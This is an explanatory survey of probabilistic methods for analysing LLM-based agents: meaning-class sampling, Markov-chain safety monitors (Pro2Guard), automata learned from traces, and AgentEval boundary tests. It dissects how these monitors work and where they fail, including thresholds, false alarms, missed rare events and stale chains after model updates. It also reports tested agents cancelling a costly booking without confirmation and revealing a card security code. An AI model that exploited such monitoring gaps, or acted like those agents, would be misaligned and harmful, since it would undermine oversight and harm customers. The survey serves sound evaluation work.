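The simplest model of this kind has one step, from an input to the meaning of the output. Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman (2025), in *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software*, run an LLM many times on the same input and group outputs that mean the same thing into meaning classes. The share of runs in each class estimates how likely the LLM is to produce that meaning.

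Baldonado and colleagues call the result of repeated runs aligned if the most common class is correct, and concentrated if that class contains at least half of the runs. Suppose an LLM is asked for the capital of Australia 30 times and answers Canberra 18 times, Sydney 9 times and Melbourne 3 times. The result is aligned and concentrated. If it had answered Sydney 18 times, the result would be concentrated but misaligned. The researchers consider concentrated but misaligned results the most important failures to find, since a program that trusts consistent answers would accept them.

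The framework evaluates the whole component built around the LLM, including its prompts and tools. A new version counts as an improvement if it is aligned and concentrated on every input where the old version was, and on additional inputs, and if it is misaligned and concentrated on fewer inputs than the old version.

Baldonado and colleagues' example is a component that translates descriptions of programs into formal preconditions, which must hold before a program runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. The conditions are written in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct. This task suits the method because a solver can check whether two conditions are logically equivalent. They ran Gemini 1.5 Flash 30 times on each of 62 small textbook programs.

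| Result | Original version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and concentrated | 46 | 57 |
| Aligned, not concentrated | 3 | 1 |
| Misaligned and concentrated | 6 | 2 |
| Misaligned, not concentrated | 7 | 2 |

The idea for the modification came from one of the six programs in the third row, which should find the first occurrence of a value in a list. The most common postcondition allowed any occurrence, not just the first. The LLM had written the missing condition in another context, so the researchers suspected that it had trouble sorting out the description and translating it at the same time. The modified version separates the preconditions from the postconditions in the description.

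Baldonado and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and they measured the improvement on the same programs that had suggested it. The totals also hide that the modified version's two misaligned and concentrated programs were misaligned but not concentrated in the original. For one of them, the original produced 20 different meanings, which would have warned a user that something was wrong, while the modified version gives the same wrong meaning at least half the time.

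Thirty runs is also a small sample for deciding whether a result is concentrated. A class with a true probability of 55% would appear in fewer than half of 30 runs about 23% of the time.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) includes two more sources of variation, the wording of the prompt and the reader's interpretation of the output. It represents all three as one sampling tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a probability. A filter selects the part of the tree to study, and an objective defines which texts count as the same. Meaning classes correspond to hard clustering, an objective that puts each text in exactly one group. Soft clustering uses degrees of similarity instead.

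Suppose 80% of users type "What is the capital of Scotland?" and get the answer Edinburgh 95% of the time, while the rest type "capital scotland" and get it 70% of the time. The overall probability of Edinburgh is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90

Thirty runs of only one prompt would estimate either 0.95 or 0.70 and would not show that the two prompts differ. Herbold and Lemmerich offer a common notation for such calculations, but a tester would still need a method for choosing the prompts.

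### From an agent's actions to a Markov chain

An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a tool, and receives the result. Baldonado and colleagues suggest grouping actions that have the same meaning into one state. A Markov chain could then describe the agent's behaviour, given a fixed pattern of user requests and tool results.

*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar Markov chain to predict when an agent is about to do something unsafe. The tool works in five steps.

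1. Run the agent repeatedly and record the traces.
2. Describe each moment in a trace by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so k conditions give at most 2ᵏ states.
3. Count the transitions between states and convert the counts into probabilities.
4. While the agent works, identify its current state and calculate the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there.
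5. Intervene if that probability exceeds a threshold.

People largely define the states. An expert can choose the conditions that define them or take these from safety guidelines, and a program can extract some from documentation. The developer also specifies which states and transitions are possible. Unlike LUNA, Pro2Guard doesn't need anyone to judge the recorded runs, because the definition of the unsafe state serves as the oracle. Pro2Guard misses any danger that this definition leaves out.

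In the microwave example, the chain gives a risk of 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a threshold of 0.05, Pro2Guard would intervene before the agent turned the microwave on. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or carry out a preset action such as slowing a car. Its "reflect" option warns the LLM about the risk and lets it choose another action.

### Calculating the risk

An example chain has two ordinary states, s0 and s1. From s0, the agent goes to s1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes safely. From s1, it becomes unsafe with probability 0.3, returns to s0 with probability 0.5, and finishes with probability 0.2. Let u₀ and u₁ be the probabilities of ever becoming unsafe from s0 and s1.

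u₀ = 0.2 × u₁

u₁ = 0.3 + 0.5 × u₀

Substituting the first equation into the second gives u₁ = 0.3 + 0.1 × u₁, so u₁ = 1/3 and u₀ = 1/15. The calculation includes runs that return to s0 any number of times. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor does nothing at s0 and intervenes at s1.

Suppose the monitor intervenes by stopping the agent. On average, three of every 15 runs from s0 reach s1, and the monitor stops all three, although only one would have become unsafe. The share of runs that finish therefore falls from 14/15 to 12/15. Even though the chain is perfectly accurate, a risk of 1/3 at s1 means that two of every three stops are unnecessary. A threshold of 0.05 would be worse, because the monitor would stop every run at s0.

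### Results for a household agent

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's LLM and 30 traces per task. A run can complete its task and still be unsafe. Each threshold in the table is the predicted risk above which the monitor intervenes. AgentSpec is an earlier tool that enforces hand-written rules.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
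|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Stop, threshold 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop, threshold 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, threshold 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Reflect, threshold 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the lowest threshold, stopping the agent prevents nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. At 0.5 and 0.7, stopping does worse than AgentSpec in both columns. Reflect is a more reasonable compromise, although it completes fewer tasks than AgentSpec. The paper's abstract gives Reflect's completion rate as 80.4%, but that figure is relative to the completion rate without a monitor (47.7/59.4).

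A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by roughly the same proportion. At a threshold of 0.5, Pro2Guard reduces unsafe runs by 47% and completed tasks by 31%. This is better than random stopping, but the difference is modest for a tool that needs its own model of each task.

Speed is less of a problem. Calculating the risk takes about 430 milliseconds per decision, but the chain doesn't change during a run, so Pro2Guard can calculate it for every state in advance. Looking up the risk then takes 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states. Stopping a run early also avoids some LLM calls, and Pro2Guard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec.

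### False alarms on the road

The second test used a simulated car controlled by Apollo, a self-driving system that isn't an LLM. The first version of the paper reports that Pro2Guard predicted all the violations in seven scenarios, five involving traffic laws and two involving collisions, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. A revised version, which renames the tool ProbGuard, adds a test on safe drives.

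| Risk threshold | Scenarios predicted | Warning time | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 s | 0% |

The long warnings come from a setting that also raises an alarm on every safe drive, so predicting all seven violations at that setting doesn't show that the method can tell unsafe drives from safe ones. The setting with no false alarms missed six of the seven violations. These figures come from two versions of the paper, and the predictions may have changed slightly between them.

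The two versions define the threshold in opposite ways, which makes the contrast easy to miss. The first intervenes when the predicted risk rises above the threshold, while the revision intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below it. Both report good results at 0.3, but the revision's 0.3 is equivalent to a risk threshold of 0.7 in the first version.

A scenario with a left turn in traffic helps to explain the false alarms. Wang and colleagues list three states the car can be in before the drive ends, with collision risks of 42%, 47% and 57%, so a threshold of 30% raises an alarm in all three. The risks are probably so high because the traces came from a scenario designed to be dangerous. A chain learned from such traces will overestimate the risk of ordinary driving. The calculation took about 0.1 seconds, which is acceptable if the monitor doesn't have to check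 every movement of the car.

### Choosing states without an expert

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) defines an agent's state as its most recent action. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, both searches lead to the same state. For twelve collections of agent traces, this rule produced automata with 7 to 43 states, each built in at most 110 milliseconds.

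Failure prediction starts by replaying a trace through the machine and recording features such as how often the trace visits each state and how improbable its steps are. A classifier then learns from these features, using runs with known outcomes. For SWE-agent, which fixes bugs in software, the ROC AUC was 0.80 with these features, compared with 0.72 with simpler ones such as the trace's length and the count of each action. The highest ROC AUC on any collection was 0.94.

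These figures are for complete traces. A simpler monitor flagged SWE-agent runs after 32% of their steps on average, with an F1 score of 0.904. But 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. A quarter of the way through a run, features from the machine ranked failures above successes with a ROC AUC of 0.66, which is a weak basis for stopping an agent.

An LLM can also choose the states. In *ATLAS* (2026), an LLM condenses the traces of an agent that tests computer systems for security holes. An algorithm called Alergia then builds a Markov chain by merging states with statistically similar continuations. The chain was built from 20 traces, and every observed path eventually succeeded. This is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that failed 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs.

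### Rare events and history

A small sample is a bigger problem when the missing event is dangerous. If an agent does something unsafe in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that it won't appear in any of 30 traces, and simple counting would then give an estimated risk of zero.

Pro2Guard can reduce this problem with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number to the count of every possible transition. Suppose 30 recorded steps leave a state with four possible successors, and none leads to the unsafe one. Adding 1 to each count gives the unsafe step a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. With ten recorded steps, the estimate would be 1/14, or about 7%. Smoothing keeps the estimate above zero, but here its value depends only on the amount of data and the number of possible successors.

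Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes between 185 and 1,016 traces, but they used 30. Even with the larger numbers of traces, the error could be greater than the risk at s0, which is 1/15. The calculation also assumes that the chosen states are adequate.

By contrast, Cho and colleagues delete any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of a state. This removes harmless digressions, but it could also remove the only record of an unauthorised payment by an agent, which a safety monitor may need. They estimate that about 693 traces are enough to observe all 51 transitions of the SWE-agent machine with 95% probability, if each occurs in at least 1% of traces. This estimate is for observing each transition once, but a transition generally has to occur at least twice to be kept.

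The chain can also be wrong because it ignores how the agent reached a state, and collecting more traces doesn't fix this error. Suppose the agent in the worked example is always safe on its first visit to s1 but often becomes unsafe on its second, after a failed attempt. The chain averages the two visits, so it overestimates the risk on the first and underestimates it on the second.

A developer can correct this by including the relevant history in the state, for example with the condition "the agent has been to s1 before". In one example, Wang and colleagues use a condition that records whether the agent has left the stove unattended for too long. For the car, they check the previous 100 moments for a violation of the law. Each extra condition can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each state.

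Cho and colleagues found that using up to five previous actions to predict SWE-agent's next action reduced the average uncertainty from 1.07 to 0.74 bits. But basing the failure predictor's measures of improbability on two previous actions instead of one lowered its average ROC AUC by 0.02.

### Generating tests from an agent's model

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that uses a learned model to write tests for customer-service agents. AgentEval can reach the agent only through its chat window. It looks for faults at boundaries, the points where the agent should check something before it continues, such as whether the customer really wants to cancel a booking.

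AgentEval first holds 12 conversations with the agent, or 16 with the bank's agent. An LLM labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and gives the same label to replies that differ only in wording. The activities become the states of a graph. An arrow joins two activities if one directly followed the other, and is labeled with what the user did in between.

The labels let a tester try to reach a state by repeating the user's actions along a path. AgentEval uses an LLM to write tests that disturb the conversation at each state. For example, the customer may ask for "the details of my reservation" before the agent knows which reservation they mean. The agent passes if it asks for the missing information. An LLM plays the customer, and a separate LLM call judges the transcript.

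Lin and colleagues tested agents for an airline, a shop, a phone company and a bank. With up to 50 boundary tests per agent, AgentEval covered 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries on average. Without the graph, the LLM had only the recorded conversations and covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. The graph therefore makes the tests more varied, but an LLM can find most of that variety from the conversations alone.

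The tests found serious faults. When a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking, the airline's agent did so without asking for confirmation, so it was too late when the customer withdrew the request in the next message. The bank's agent read out a card's stored security code to a customer who had given the wrong one.

Another LLM, which had access to the agent's source code, checked AgentEval's verdicts. Based on these checks, the reported false-alarm rates were 3% to 7% of the runs in which the agent behaved correctly. But the researchers could confirm by hand only 43 of the 81 boundary-test failures that this LLM accepted. Counting the false alarms it did catch, probably fewer than half of the reported failures were real. A developer would still have to read the transcript of each reported failure, though this is much less work than reading every transcript.

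The graph doesn't show what the agent should do. If an agent never asked for confirmation, the graph would have no confirmation state, and the LLM writing the tests would have to notice the omission. AgentEval also writes functional tests, which repeat successful conversations and expect the same prices and other values. If the agent originally quoted a wrong price, such a test could fail a later version for quoting the right one.

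### After the LLM changes

A company that runs a closed LLM can replace it at any time, and a chain learned from the old one may then give wrong risks. In the worked example, suppose an update raises the probability of going from s0 to s1 from 0.2 to 0.7. The real risk at s0 becomes

u₀ = 0.7 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.32

This is above the threshold of 0.2, but a monitor with the old chain still calculates 1/15 and does nothing at s0.

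Results from Cho and colleagues suggest that an agent's possible transitions differ less between LLMs than the probabilities of those transitions do. They built a separate state machine for each of four LLMs from traces of the same customer-service tasks. These machines had nearly the same states and shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. A single machine built from all four LLMs' traces could replay every step by each LLM, but this is weaker evidence because the machine was built from those same traces. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the choice of LLM does.

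Predicting failures depended more on the LLM. Predictors had an average ROC AUC of 0.877 when trained and tested on the same LLM, compared with 0.786 when tested on a different one. After an LLM update, a developer could therefore probably keep the list of states but should re-estimate the probabilities.

New runs can also show whether the old probabilities still hold. If the old chain were right, the chance that at least seven of ten new runs would go from s0 to s1 on their first step would be less than one in a thousand. A small change takes many more runs to detect. With an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, about 500 runs would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.20 to 0.25.

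Lin and colleagues designed AgentEval's tests to be rerun after each update. The tests specify goals and hints rather than exact messages, so the LLM that plays the customer can adapt if the updated agent words its questions differently. If an update adds activities, the tester has to explore the agent again to find them.
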